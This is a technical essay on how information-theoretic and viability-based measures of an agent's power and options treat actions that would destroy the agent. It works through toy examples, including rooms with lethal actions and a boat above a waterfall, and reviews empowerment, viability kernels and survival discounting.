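# Measuring an agent's power and options when some of the options would destroy it

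## What measures of power count, and how destruction enters the count

A measure of power assigns an agent's situation a number that grows with what the agent can do or bring about from there. The agent may be an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. Researchers in artificial life and robotics built such measures to make agents behave sensibly without a particular task. Economists similarly compare menus of options to assess how much freedom of choice a person has. AI safety researchers want these measures partly to detect when a machine is gathering power, and partly to give machines the task of preserving human power. Most of these measures start from some kind of count.

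Counting an agent's options overstates its power when some of them would destroy it. Someone at the edge of a cliff can do almost everything that someone in a meadow can do, and can also step, dive or run off the edge. Hardly anyone would say that these extra options make a person more powerful, but a plain count of actions implies that they do, and so do far more refined measures under some conditions.

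### Two rooms

Most work on the subject uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent in a state picks an action and the next state follows with known probabilities. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The horizon of a measure is the number of future steps it covers. Modellers usually represent death or destruction by an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. A lethal action leads to the destroyed state with probability 1.

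Two small rooms show how measures differ. Room A has eight actions, of which seven kill the agent and one leaves it where it is. Room B has three actions, none of them lethal. Each leads to a different position in the room, and the same three actions are available at every position.

If we count actions, Room A offers more options than Room B, 8 to 3, and the gap widens with the horizon. Over five steps, there are 32,768 action sequences in Room A and 243 in Room B. But the agent survives all 243 sequences in Room B and only one in Room A, the one that repeats the safe action five times, so an agent that intends to survive has no choice of actions in Room A.

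### Empowerment

Counting actions is a flawed measure of power even when none of them is deadly, because some actions make no difference. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) start from mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player. They object that different actions may have the same result, and that one action may have different results on different occasions. They instead treat the link between what an agent does and what it later perceives as a communication channel, and measure how much information could pass through it.

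In information theory, entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a random quantity before anyone observes it. Eight equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 3 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains when X is known. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information a sender could achieve by choosing how often to send each signal.

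Empowerment is the channel capacity, in bits, from an agent's actions to the later states it can observe. For a horizon of n steps from a state s,

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n\,;\,S_n \mid s)$$

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The agent is both sender and receiver. It encodes a message in its actions, and the score is the size of the largest message it could reliably recover from its sensor reading n steps later. The maximising distribution is used only to score the state, so an agent with high empowerment could make a large difference but may well do nothing.

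In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(Sₙ|A) is zero. The remaining term, H(Sₙ), is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. *Empowerment — An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) derives from this that empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. On an open grid where an agent can step in four directions or stand still, empowerment is log₂ 5 for one step and log₂ 13 for two. An agent with a hundred actions has zero empowerment if all the actions have indistinguishable effects.

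In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted the measure to serve as a utility function that any organism could use, without reference to a task, and that would help it survive the long stretches when evolution gives no feedback. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Their later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), describes the measure as the options "available and visible to the organism". It says the main advantage of using information theory is that the result does not depend on what any action or state means. The measure's trouble with lethal actions also comes from ignoring those meanings.

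### Scoring the rooms

Both rooms are deterministic, so their one-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes one step ahead. With death as a single state, Room A has two outcomes, "still in the room" and "dead", which give log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Room B has three positions, which give log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Room B now ranks higher, as it should, because Room A's seven lethal actions all lead to the same outcome and count only once.

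The collapse depends on how the modeller represents death. If the seven actions kill the agent in different ways (by fire, by drowning, by a fall) and the model keeps a separate absorbing state for each, Room A has eight distinguishable outcomes and scores 3 bits.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 8 | 3 |
| One-step empowerment, death as one state | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
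| One-step empowerment, two kinds of death | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| One-step empowerment, seven kinds of death | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |

With two kinds of death, Room A ties with Room B on empowerment, and a third kind puts Room A ahead. A longer horizon doesn't change these scores, because the formula depends only on the state after the last step. After five steps or fifty, the agent in Room A is either alive in the room or dead in one of the available ways, and the agent in Room B is at one of three positions.

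The horizon starts to matter if the receiver sees the whole trajectory. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines empowerment this way and also lets the agent choose each action based on what it has seen so far. With seven kinds of death, Room A then has 8 distinguishable trajectories over one step, 15 over two and 22 over three, since the agent can choose when it dies as well as how. Room B has 3, 9 and 27. It overtakes Room A at the third step, and the gap grows quickly after that because trajectories in Room B keep branching, while those in Room A stop branching once the agent dies.

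Under the original definition, whether different deaths count as one outcome or several depends on what the agent's sensors can distinguish. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of someone who turns the page of a book with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if one looks only at the page, but different if one also feels which hand moved. A strict reading of their agent-centred approach favours counting all deaths as one outcome, since a dead agent presumably perceives nothing. Many applications, though, use the full state of the world instead of the sensor reading. Deaths in different corners of a grid then count as separate outcomes only if the programmer keeps the dead agent's coordinates in the state.

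### The argument that a dead agent scores zero

Several papers hold that empowerment already accounts for death without modification. The argument goes back to a footnote in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, where Klyubin and colleagues consider adding a predator to a maze. They propose assuming that all actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent. This makes the eaten agent's empowerment zero, so the predator affects the score without any explicit penalty for being eaten.

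Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, applied empowerment to balancing tasks, where the wrong action leads to a "death" that they call "naturally represented by zero empowerment". Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with death and conclude that an empowerment-maximising agent has a natural drive to avoid dying. In an experiment in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), simulated agents that followed 15-step empowerment built a bridge and avoided harm. The paper attributes their survival to the fact that dying would have meant losing influence.

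Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the boldest version of this argument in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They start from the same observation, that no action taken in a terminal state has any effect, and infer that more empowerment corresponds "in expectation" to a greater ability to avoid death.

Every absorbing state scores zero at every horizon, however many such states the model has, so an agent with a positive score is not yet dead. But a higher score does not necessarily mean a safer position, because a living agent's score depends on how many different outcomes lie ahead of it, and death is one of those outcomes.

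In an even smaller room, an agent with only one safe action has one possible future and scores 0 bits, the same as a dead agent. Adding a lethal action creates a second distinguishable outcome and raises the score to 1 bit. The agent has gained only a way to die, but the score still rises because the calculation doesn't use the dead state's own score, which is zero. The same thing happens in Room B, where the agent has more options to begin with and adding a trapdoor over a pit raises the score from 1.58 bits to 2.

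Adding an action can never lower the capacity. The capacity is a maximum over all distributions of actions, including those that give the new action probability zero, so the old score is always still available. At worst, a lethal action adds nothing, as happens when another action already leads to the same death. Any measure that lowers a room's score for its traps must therefore differ from plain channel capacity.

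Jung and colleagues give an example of this in an environment with three states and two actions. State 3 is absorbing. In state 2, one action is safe and keeps the agent where it is, while the other is lethal and always leads to state 3. Their table lists an effective number of outcomes for each state, the logarithm of which is the empowerment. State 3 has a value of 1 at every horizon, which gives the zero empowerment that the argument relies on. State 2 has a value of 2 at every horizon from one step to five, and this is the highest one-step value in the table. State 1 has a one-step value of only 1.71, even though the more dangerous of its two actions kills with a probability of just 20 percent. State 1 has the higher value over two steps, at 2.17, but by five steps its value has fallen to 2.02.

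The table's second column is computed with all action sequences equally likely instead of with the maximising distribution. In that column, the value of state 2 falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five, because 31 of the 32 five-step sequences end in death. Jung and colleagues prefer empowerment because it stays steady, reflecting the two distinct choices however many sequences lead to the same place. They are right about influence, since an agent in state 2 does control whether it will exist, and some people would call that a power worth having. But empowerment was supposed to stand in for preparedness and survival, and the falling value is more informative about those. Equal weights still do not solve the problem of Room A, which has seven kinds of death. Room A again scores 3 bits at one step, and its score settles near 2.8 as the horizon grows.

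### When the argument works in practice

If the argument proves so little, we have to explain why the experiments succeeded. In one task, Jung and colleagues simulated a bicycle that counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees from vertical. The fallen state is absorbing. At each step, the controller computed the empowerment of every state it could enter next, using all 125 sequences of three actions, and moved to the state with the highest value. The controller had no explicit instruction to avoid falling, but it kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds.

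It worked because of the way bicycles fall. Near the point of no return every action ends on the ground, so the distinguishable futures thin out before the fall comes, and a controller that climbs towards higher empowerment steers away in good time. Danger and loss of control arrive together. In Room A they come apart, since the safe action is always there and always works, and the agent has full control over which of its deaths it will die. (The researchers also picked the horizon informally, as the shortest that gave the desired behaviour, and set the noise level by trial and error, so the results show that empowerment can protect an agent and leave open how often it would.)

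More generally, empowerment falls with a danger that the agent cannot influence, and it stays level or rises with a danger that the agent can bring on itself. Suppose that in Room B a falling rock kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever it does. The rock acts like noise in a communication channel, and one-step empowerment drops from 1.58 bits to 0.9 × 1.58, or 1.43 bits. Over five steps, it drops to 0.94 bits.

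Options that would destroy an agent can do harm even if the agent never takes them. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor between the two rooms and moves to whichever has the higher one-step empowerment. With seven kinds of death available in Room A, the agent goes there. Once inside, it compares 3 bits for staying with 0 bits for each of the deaths, so it stays forever. It survives, but it has given up a room with three live options for a room with one, because Room A scored higher on the measure.

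The reply also holds only if the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose that one time in five the agent's choice is replaced by an action drawn at random from those in the room, which is about the rate of random movement in a taxi-driving example that Jung and colleagues use. Room A's score falls to 1.84 bits and Room B's to 0.89, so the agent in the corridor still picks Room A. Even if it always tries to stay put in Room A, it has a 17.5 percent chance of dying at every step, so its chance of surviving ten steps is about 15 percent.

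### What a designer has to decide

To build a measure without this fault, one must first define destruction, including how many destroyed states the model has and which actions count as avoiding them. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), for instance, computes empowerment only on the viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids destruction forever. Treating destruction as an absorbing state is also open to dispute. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out that entropy rises when a real body falls apart, so a dead state with no entropy is a convenient simplification used in toy models.

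Most real actions carry some risk of destroying the agent without making it certain, so the designer has to decide how much a given risk should reduce an option's worth. The score also depends on whether it covers only where the agent ends up or everything on the way, as path entropy does by summing the unpredictability of future actions and states. POWER and individual power depart further by counting the goals an agent could achieve instead of outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues for this approach on the ground that empowerment misses non-local facts about an agent's control over its environment.

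The designer needs requirements for judging the candidate measures. The small room example suggests that adding a lethal action should never raise the score. The score must also be computable, even though eight actions over ten steps already make more than a billion sequences. Outside toy problems, the agent has to learn which actions are lethal without trying them all. If the measure is used as a goal for an AI system, someone must choose whose power the system should raise and whose destruction counts against it.

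## Deciding what counts as destruction and which actions avoid it

Death in the two rooms is instant and obvious, but failure in most real systems is less clear-cut. The designer of a measure that accounts for destruction must therefore first choose a failure set, the states that count as destroyed. The mathematics leaves this choice open. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) lets the user put any states in the set, and for its simulated running robot the set includes reversing direction as well as falling over.

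### Where to draw the line

Designers often define destruction by setting a limit on some quantity, such as energy or damage. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) simulate a satellite that fails if it gets too close to the planet or leaves radio range, where it would be intact but lost to its operators. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) sets a maximum level of infection, and exceeding it counts as failing to control the epidemic.

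The designer must also decide whether failure is permanent. Heim and colleagues assume that it is, so a failed system has no meaningful next state and someone has to reset or replace it. But a robot that falls over and gets back up has only lost some time. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, prove results for both cases and call the recoverable one more challenging. If the agent can keep collecting value after it fails, it has less reason to avoid failing.

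A failure set cannot represent partial losses. Suppose the seven lethal actions in Room A instead knocked the agent out for a day. If unconsciousness counts as failure, the agent still has only one acceptable action. If it doesn't, the agent has eight, and the lost day doesn't affect the count. A designer who considers the lost day a partial loss has to represent it in another part of the measure.

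The number of destroyed states changed Room A's empowerment, but it doesn't affect the methods below. They only test whether the agent enters the failure set, so they treat death by fire and death by drowning the same.

### The objection that death has high entropy

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* objects to the maximum occupancy principle, the proposal that agents act to maximise path entropy, because the entropy of a real body rises when it dies. As the boundary between the body and its surroundings breaks down, its matter drifts towards thermal equilibrium, the state of highest entropy, so an agent that truly sought entropy should find death attractive. The paper argues that simulated agents avoid death because the programmer has already divided the world into the agent's actions and everything else, and has assumed that the actions stop at death, making it an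 absorbing state with nothing left to vary.

A defender of the principle can reply that a corpse's entropy adds nothing to the score, because a corpse takes no actions. The paper notes that the principle's main experiments, by default, count only the entropy of the agent's actions and give the entropy of the resulting states a weight of zero.

Empowerment handles this objection even better, because mutual information subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Suppose the world jumps at random among 1,000 states after the agent dies. The entropy of the next state is about 10 bits, and knowing every action the agent "took" doesn't reduce it, so empowerment is zero.

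These replies deal with the attraction of death, but they still rely on the modeller to draw the boundary by specifying which variables are the agent's actions. With action entropy, the modeller must also specify when those actions cease, because a policy's entropy depends only on the probabilities it gives to the actions. An agent that picks with equal probability among three disconnected levers scores 1.58 bits per step, whether or not it has been destroyed, until the modeller removes the levers. Its empowerment over the levers is zero even if the modeller leaves them in, because they no longer move anything.

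This is a small concession for a measure of power, because power always belongs to someone and anyone defining the measure has to specify whose power it is anyway. The objection is a more serious problem for the hope of deriving a will to survive from entropy alone.

### The viability kernel

An agent that only avoids the failure set one step at a time may reach a state where it is still alive but every path leads to destruction. The standard tool for finding such states is the viability kernel, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in *Viability Theory* (1991). The kernel is the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids destruction forever, and a viable action is one that keeps the agent inside it.

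Consider a rowing boat above a waterfall. There are six states, and in each the crew can row or drift:

| State | Rowing leads to | Drifting leads to | Viable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harbour | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Calm water | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Current | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Rapids | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5. Brink | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6. Over the falls | 6 | 6 | 0 |

To compute the kernel, we start with every state that isn't destroyed, which gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. We then delete each state that has no action leading to a state still on the list, and repeat until nothing changes.

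1. In the first round, both actions at the brink lead over the falls, so we delete state 5. The rapids survive this round because rowing there leads to the brink, which was still on the list when the round began.
2. In the second round, rowing in the rapids leads to a deleted state and drifting leads over the falls, so we delete state 4.
3. In the third round, the crew can hold its position in the current by rowing, and the harbour and the calm water also have safe actions. Nothing changes, and the kernel is {1, 2, 3}.

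A crew in the rapids is alive and has a choice, since rowing lets it survive one more step, but it will be destroyed whatever it does. A crew in the current can survive forever, but only by rowing at every step, and it can never return to the harbour.

The procedure always ends, because each round either deletes a state or stops. The remaining states form the largest set in which the agent can stay. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* includes a computer-checkable proof of the underlying theorem for finite models.

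In the boat example, the kernel is still {1, 2, 3} if we count the boat as lost at the brink, or even in the rapids, because it was doomed in those states anyway. If we count it as lost in the current, the kernel shrinks to {1, 2}. A designer can therefore be vague about when destruction happens once it is unavoidable, but has to be careful about states from which the agent could have carried on.

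### Counting viable actions

The kernel identifies the states from which an agent can survive, but doesn't measure how much room the agent has in choosing its actions. Heim and colleagues define a safety measure, Λ, as the number of viable actions at each state or, if actions vary continuously, the volume they fill.

The paper's example is a toy spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity is stronger closer to the ground. The ship can fire its thrusters at two levels or let itself fall. States 1 to 3 form the kernel, and state 5 is the crash. In state 4, the ship is still in the air but can't avoid crashing. State 3 has Λ = 1 because only one action there lets the ship avoid ever crashing.

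Room A has Λ = 1 and Room B has Λ = 3, no matter how many kinds of death the model distinguishes. Adding a trapdoor over a pit to Room B leaves its score at 3. This meets the requirement that a lethal action should never raise the score, which channel capacity did not meet.

As a measure of power, Λ still counts actions that make no difference. If we put two buttons in Room A that do nothing, its score rises to 3 and ties with Room B's, although the agent in Room A can still bring about only one future in which it lives. The continuous version also depends on how we measure the actions. It can compare two positions of the same robot, but comparing a robot that steers by angle with one that steers by force would mean little.

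Λ also doesn't measure how many safe actions the agent will have after its next one. Suppose a hallway has two safe doors, each leading to a copy of Room A. The hallway scores 2, but whichever door the agent takes, it will then be in a room that scores 1. This contradicts Heim and colleagues' claim that an agent in a safe level set, meaning the states where Λ exceeds a chosen minimum, can keep choosing actions that maintain this minimum indefinitely. The claim is true for a minimum of zero, since every viable action leads to a state with another viable action, but false for a minimum of 1 in the hallway. To get the guarantee, one would have to add the low-scoring states to the failure set and run the deletion procedure again.

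Massiani and colleagues (2025) extend the count to future steps by connecting it to entropy. If a policy never takes an unviable action, its entropy at any state is at most the logarithm of Λ, which is 0 bits in Room A and 1.58 bits in Room B. They use the discounted sum of this entropy over future steps as a proxy for the number of viable actions in the long run. The hallway would then score lower than Room B both because it has fewer doors and because of where it leads.

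### Recovering the kernel from a penalty

The deletion procedure needs a list of all the states and where every action leads. *Safe Value Functions* describes another method, based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise its total reward. The designer subtracts a penalty whenever the agent enters the failure set and computes the value of each state, which is the highest total reward the agent can achieve from there. A discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step it is delayed.

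If the boat example has no rewards, a penalty of 1 for going over the falls and a discount factor of 0.9, then the harbour, the calm water and the current all have value 0, because the crew can avoid the penalty forever. At the brink the penalty is one step away, so the value is −0.9. In the rapids the crew can delay it until the second step, so the value is −0.81. Here the kernel is the set of states whose value is at least 0, and with no reward, any positive penalty gives the same kernel.

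When the agent also has a task, a small penalty for destruction may not keep it alive, because the rewards it collects on the way to destruction can outweigh the penalty. Massiani and colleagues prove that if there is a limit on how long the agent can last once destruction is unavoidable, then any penalty above some finite threshold is enough. Every optimal policy is then safe and does the task as well as any safe policy can. If the agent can recover from failure, the same holds with a higher threshold, because the penalty must also outweigh the rewards the agent can collect after failing.

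The penalty needed to recover the kernel can be far larger than the rewards. For the satellite with no task, a penalty of 1 was enough. When the designers gave it a reward of 1 for being near the target height, regardless of speed, it could earn reward while on its way to failure, and the penalty had to rise to 111. When they instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to be 136.

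A slow failure requires an especially large penalty, because discounting shrinks the penalty before it arrives. In another of the paper's examples, a robot loses reward while it drives along a shelf and gains reward while it falls off. With the settings in the paper's plots, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and, by the same formula, 39 if it lasts three. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the first state from which failure is inevitable, which is the rapids in the boat example, instead of waiting for the crash.

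Standard learning algorithms can estimate values of this kind, which makes the method attractive for systems too large for the deletion procedure. But the guarantee covers only systems without randomness, and the paper leaves open whether it holds when a neural network approximates the values. The result also doesn't rank viable states by how much power the agent has in them. With zero reward, the harbour and the current both have value 0, though the crew has far more freedom in the harbour.

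### Empowerment inside the kernel

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* tries to capture both survival and influence, using an agent on a small ring that can move left, move right or repair itself. The state records the agent's position, its remaining budget, whether it is damaged, and a two-step clock that can affect how far each move carries it. Each action uses up some of the budget, and the agent can take only actions that the remaining budget covers. A state belongs to the kernel if at least one of those actions keeps every possible next state inside the kernel. For states in the kernel, the paper then computes feasible empowerment, which treats the agent's later position as the outcome and allows only action sequences that the starting budget covers in full.

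Two null tests check that empowerment is zero when the agent has no influence. In the first, the state changes over time but the agent has only one action, and empowerment is 0 bits at horizons of one, two and three steps. In the second, an outside schedule determines what happens next and the agent's actions have no effect. The correct model gives 0 bits, but a model that wrongly treats the schedule as the agent's action gives 1 bit, so drawing the boundary between agent and environment in the wrong place can make a powerless agent appear to have power.

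The main experiment varies the chance of damage from 0 to 0.7 and the cost of repair from 0 to 7. A state counts as safe only if the agent is undamaged and has at least one unit left in its budget. Across the 64 combinations, the kernel ranges from 56 states to none, and median empowerment from 2.32 bits to 0. Both fall to zero when the chance of damage and the cost of repair are high. The two results are partly linked by convention, because the paper sets empowerment to 0 wherever the kernel is empty.

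In a separate set of runs, the agent fails only if its budget drops below one unit, so damage no longer counts as failure. The higher noise setting then leaves the kernel at 64 states but lowers median empowerment from 1.66 to 1.15 bits. The designer's choice of failure set largely determines whether noise destroys the agent or only makes its actions less reliable.

Feasible empowerment still doesn't solve the problem of the two rooms. The budget only removes actions that exceed it, and lethal actions may fall within it. Suppose no action in Room A uses any of the budget, and the model includes seven distinct kinds of death. Room A is in the kernel because one of its actions is safe, but all eight actions are feasible. Feasible empowerment therefore counts the seven deaths as separate outcomes and is 3 bits, as before.

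The obvious fix is to calculate empowerment using only viable actions. Room A then scores 0 bits and Room B scores 1.58 bits. The two useless buttons that distorted Λ don't affect this version, because empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of viable actions, Λ | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with two useless buttons in Room A | 3 | 3 |
| Feasible empowerment, free actions and seven kinds of death | 3 bits | 1.58 bits |
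| Empowerment over viable actions only | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

### When no action is perfectly safe

So far, every action has been either safe or fatal. Suppose instead that rowing in the current carries a one in 1,000 chance of breaking an oar, which would let the boat slip into the rapids. The strict kernel requires every possible next state to be safe, so it treats rowing, with a 99.9 percent chance of survival, the same as drifting to certain death. It excludes the current and keeps only the harbour and the calm water. If there is also a one in a million chance at each step that a storm sinks the boat wherever it is, the kernel is empty, and every measure built on it gives every state the same score. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* acknowledges that its rule is conservative. In its main experiment, the kernel can remain non-empty under noise only because a repair always works when the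 agent has the resources for one.

The strict rule is easier to defend if "forever" is meant literally. A crew that survives each step with probability 0.999 has a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 steps, a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000, and no chance of lasting forever. Tolerating some risk at every step makes sense only over a finite horizon, or if the danger eventually passes. *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (2019), which requires probable rather than certain safety, treats finite and infinite horizons separately.

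Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a kernel with a confidence level β. A state belongs to it if some policy keeps the agent out of the failure set until the horizon T with probability at least β. They compute the best achievable probability backwards from the end:

$$V(T,x) = \mathbf{1}(x), \qquad V(t,x) = \mathbf{1}(x)\,\max_u \mathbb{E}\big[V(t+1,x')\big]$$

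Here **1**(x) is 1 if state x is not destroyed and 0 if it is, u is an action, and x′ is the state that follows. At the last step, the probability of survival is 1 or 0. At each earlier step, the agent picks the action with the highest average value one step later. The kernel is the set of states whose value at the start is at least β.

Their example has three safe positions, −1, 0 and 1. At each step, the agent must move one place left or right, and a disturbance may then push it one more place left or right, with a 1 percent chance of each. From either edge, the agent can step back to the middle and stay safe even if a disturbance occurs. From the middle, it has to move to an edge, where a disturbance has a 1 percent chance of pushing it out of the safe positions.

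Doyen and De Lara report that an agent starting in the middle has about a 67 percent chance of surviving 40 steps. But their calculation appears to swap two probabilities, which makes an agent in the middle usually stay there and face the 1 percent risk at almost every step. Under the rules they state, the agent faces that risk only about every other step, so its chance of survival is about 82 percent. This doesn't affect their broader point that small risks add up.

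The example also shows how much the kernel of a single system depends on the confidence level β and the horizon. The strict kernel is empty, since an agent can never stay away from the middle for good. At β = 80 percent over 40 steps, all three positions belong to the kernel. At 90 percent, one of the levels that Doyen and De Lara suggest, none of them do. If we shorten the horizon to 20 steps, all three belong to it even at 90 percent. The theory doesn't determine which horizon or confidence level is correct.

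The calculation also assumes that the disturbance at each step is independent of earlier ones. The epidemic study makes a similar assumption, which it calls strong, so that it can compute its kernel by the same backward method. Storms and epidemics tend to last for many steps, so an agent that has just met one disturbance may soon meet another.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second threshold for uncertainty about the model itself. It requires a policy that, with a chosen probability, keeps the agent in safe states until the horizon and takes only actions whose results the learned model can predict with enough confidence. The kernel therefore grows as the model becomes more certain. An unfamiliar action counts as unsafe even if it is harmless, which is prudent for a robot but understates the robot's power.

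A penalty can't simply replace the threshold. Massiani and colleagues show this with an agent that can stay safe for no reward, or take an action that earns a reward of 1 and destroys it. Their risk limit allows the destructive action with a probability of at most 10 percent, and the best policy within that limit takes it with a probability of exactly 10 percent. With a discount factor of 0.1, the best policy under a penalty always takes the destructive action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good, so the penalty doesn't enforce the limit.

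A threshold also brings back a milder form of the original problem. Suppose Room A's seven lethal actions now each have only a 0.9 percent chance of killing the agent, and we count an action as viable if it is at least 99 percent safe. Room A has eight viable actions and Room B has three, so Room A again scores higher. But an agent that chose at random among Room A's eight actions would have only a 45 percent chance of surviving 100 steps, while in Room B it would be certain to survive.

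## Discounting options by the probability of survival

The alternative to a threshold is to lower the score gradually as risk rises, by multiplying the credit for the options at each future step by the probability that the agent will be alive to use them. An agent with a 45 percent chance of reaching step 100 then gets 45 percent of the credit for the options it would have there.

### Survival as a discount factor

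Suppose an agent has b bits of choice at every step, meaning that its policy has an entropy of b, and survives each step with probability σ. It is still alive at step t with probability σᵗ. If the designer also applies a discount factor γ for delay, the total is

$$b + \gamma\sigma b + (\gamma\sigma)^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma\sigma}$$

The score depends on the survival probability σ and the discount factor γ only through their product, γσ. An agent with σ = 0.99 and no other discounting scores 100b, and so does an immortal agent with γ = 0.99. A reader therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the agent risks being destroyed or the designer chose to discount for delay.

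In the version of Room A that got past the 99 percent threshold, an agent that acts at random has 3 bits of choice and survives each step with probability 0.992. At γ = 0.99, Room A scores 169 and Room B scores 158, so the dangerous room is still slightly ahead. At γ = 0.999, Room A scores 338 and Room B scores 1,585. The ranking depends on how much weight the measure gives to the distant future, and it changes at a discount factor of about 0.991.

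The idea comes from economics. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the utility of future consumption by the probability of being alive to enjoy it. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, retraces the derivation by assuming that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments, then averaging this sum over all possible dates of death. A moment at age t contributes only to lives that last that long, so its weight is the probability of being alive at t. The discount rate is then the mortality rate plus the rate of pure time preference, the impatience that a person would have even if certain to survive. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out pure time preference and discounts the future only by the survival probabilities.

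Economists have applied the same reasoning to humanity as a whole. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on climate change, discounted the welfare of future generations by 0.1 percent a year, solely because humanity might become extinct. That rate implies about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century. The British government's usual allowance for catastrophic risk was 1 percent a year, which implies a 37 percent chance. It was higher partly because it also covered events, such as political upheavals, that could end a public project without ending humanity.

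### Using the same policy for counting and survival

Both b and σ depend on the policy, and the formula makes sense only if they are computed for the same policy. The table shows the totals for the original rooms, with seven lethal actions in Room A and γ = 0.9.

| Policy used to count options | Policy used for survival | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | Random action | 3.4 | 15.8 |
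| Random action | Safest action | 30 | 15.8 |
| Random choice among the safest actions | The same | 0 | 15.8 |

An agent that acts at random in Room A has 3 bits of choice and a one-in-eight chance of surviving each step, which gives a total of 3/(1 − 0.9 × 0.125), or about 3.4. If the designer counts options under random action but takes the survival probability from the safest policy, the total is 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. That total would apply only to an agent that uses all eight actions freely and never dies, which is impossible in Room A.

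The mistake is easy to make because the two inputs tend to come from different calculations. A designer who counts actions implicitly assumes that the agent might take any of them, but the backward calculation from the previous section gives the survival probability of the safest policy. Multiplying the count by that probability brings back the original fault.

The proof that hazard and discounting are equivalent relies on the same condition. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) compares an agent that may die with an immortal agent that discounts its rewards, and shows that any given policy has the same value for both. In its model, the hazard is drawn at the start of each episode and applies at every step, whatever the agent does. In Room A, the hazard does depend on what the agent does. It is zero if the agent takes the safe action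 and 87.5 percent if it acts at random. No single discount factor can represent the danger of such a room, so the designer has to recalculate σ for every policy.

Even with matching policies, the formula gives full credit for a choice that may kill the agent, because the survival probability only reduces the credit for later choices. The first step contributes 3 of Room A's 3.4 bits. Room A therefore scores higher than Room B whenever γ is below about 0.5, and over a single step it scores 3 bits to Room B's 1.58. One fix is to multiply the credit for each choice by the probability of surviving it, which changes the total to σb/(1 − γσ). Room A then scores 0.4 at γ = 0.9, and 0.375 over a single step.

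Neither formula meets the requirement that adding a lethal action should never raise the score. A room with one safe action scores 0. If we add a lethal action and let the agent choose at random, the score rises to 1.8 under the first formula and 0.9 under the second. To avoid this, the designer has to choose the policy more carefully, for instance by looking for the one that best combines entropy and survival, as measures of path entropy do.

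### When the hazard is unknown

A constant σ assumes that the designer knows how dangerous the world is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers a hazard that is constant but unknown. Suppose the designer's beliefs about the hazard rate λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The weight on step t is the average survival probability over all possible hazards:

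$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

With k = 0.01, the weight at step 100 is 0.50, compared with 0.37 for a known hazard of 0.01. At step 1,000, the two weights are 0.09 and 0.00005. Uncertainty about the hazard therefore gives the distant future much more weight, even though the average hazard is the same.

*Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) explains the result with the example of someone waiting for a promised payment. If the deal still holds after 80 months, the hazard is probably low, and the deal is likely to last until month 100. An agent reaches distant steps mostly in safe worlds, so the discount rate falls with distance.

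The agent should also lower its estimate of the hazard the longer it survives. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives this update for a family of beliefs that includes Sozou's. Under Sozou's belief with k = 0.01, an agent that has survived t steps should expect a hazard of 1/(100 + t), which falls from 1 percent at the start to 0.5 percent after 100 steps.

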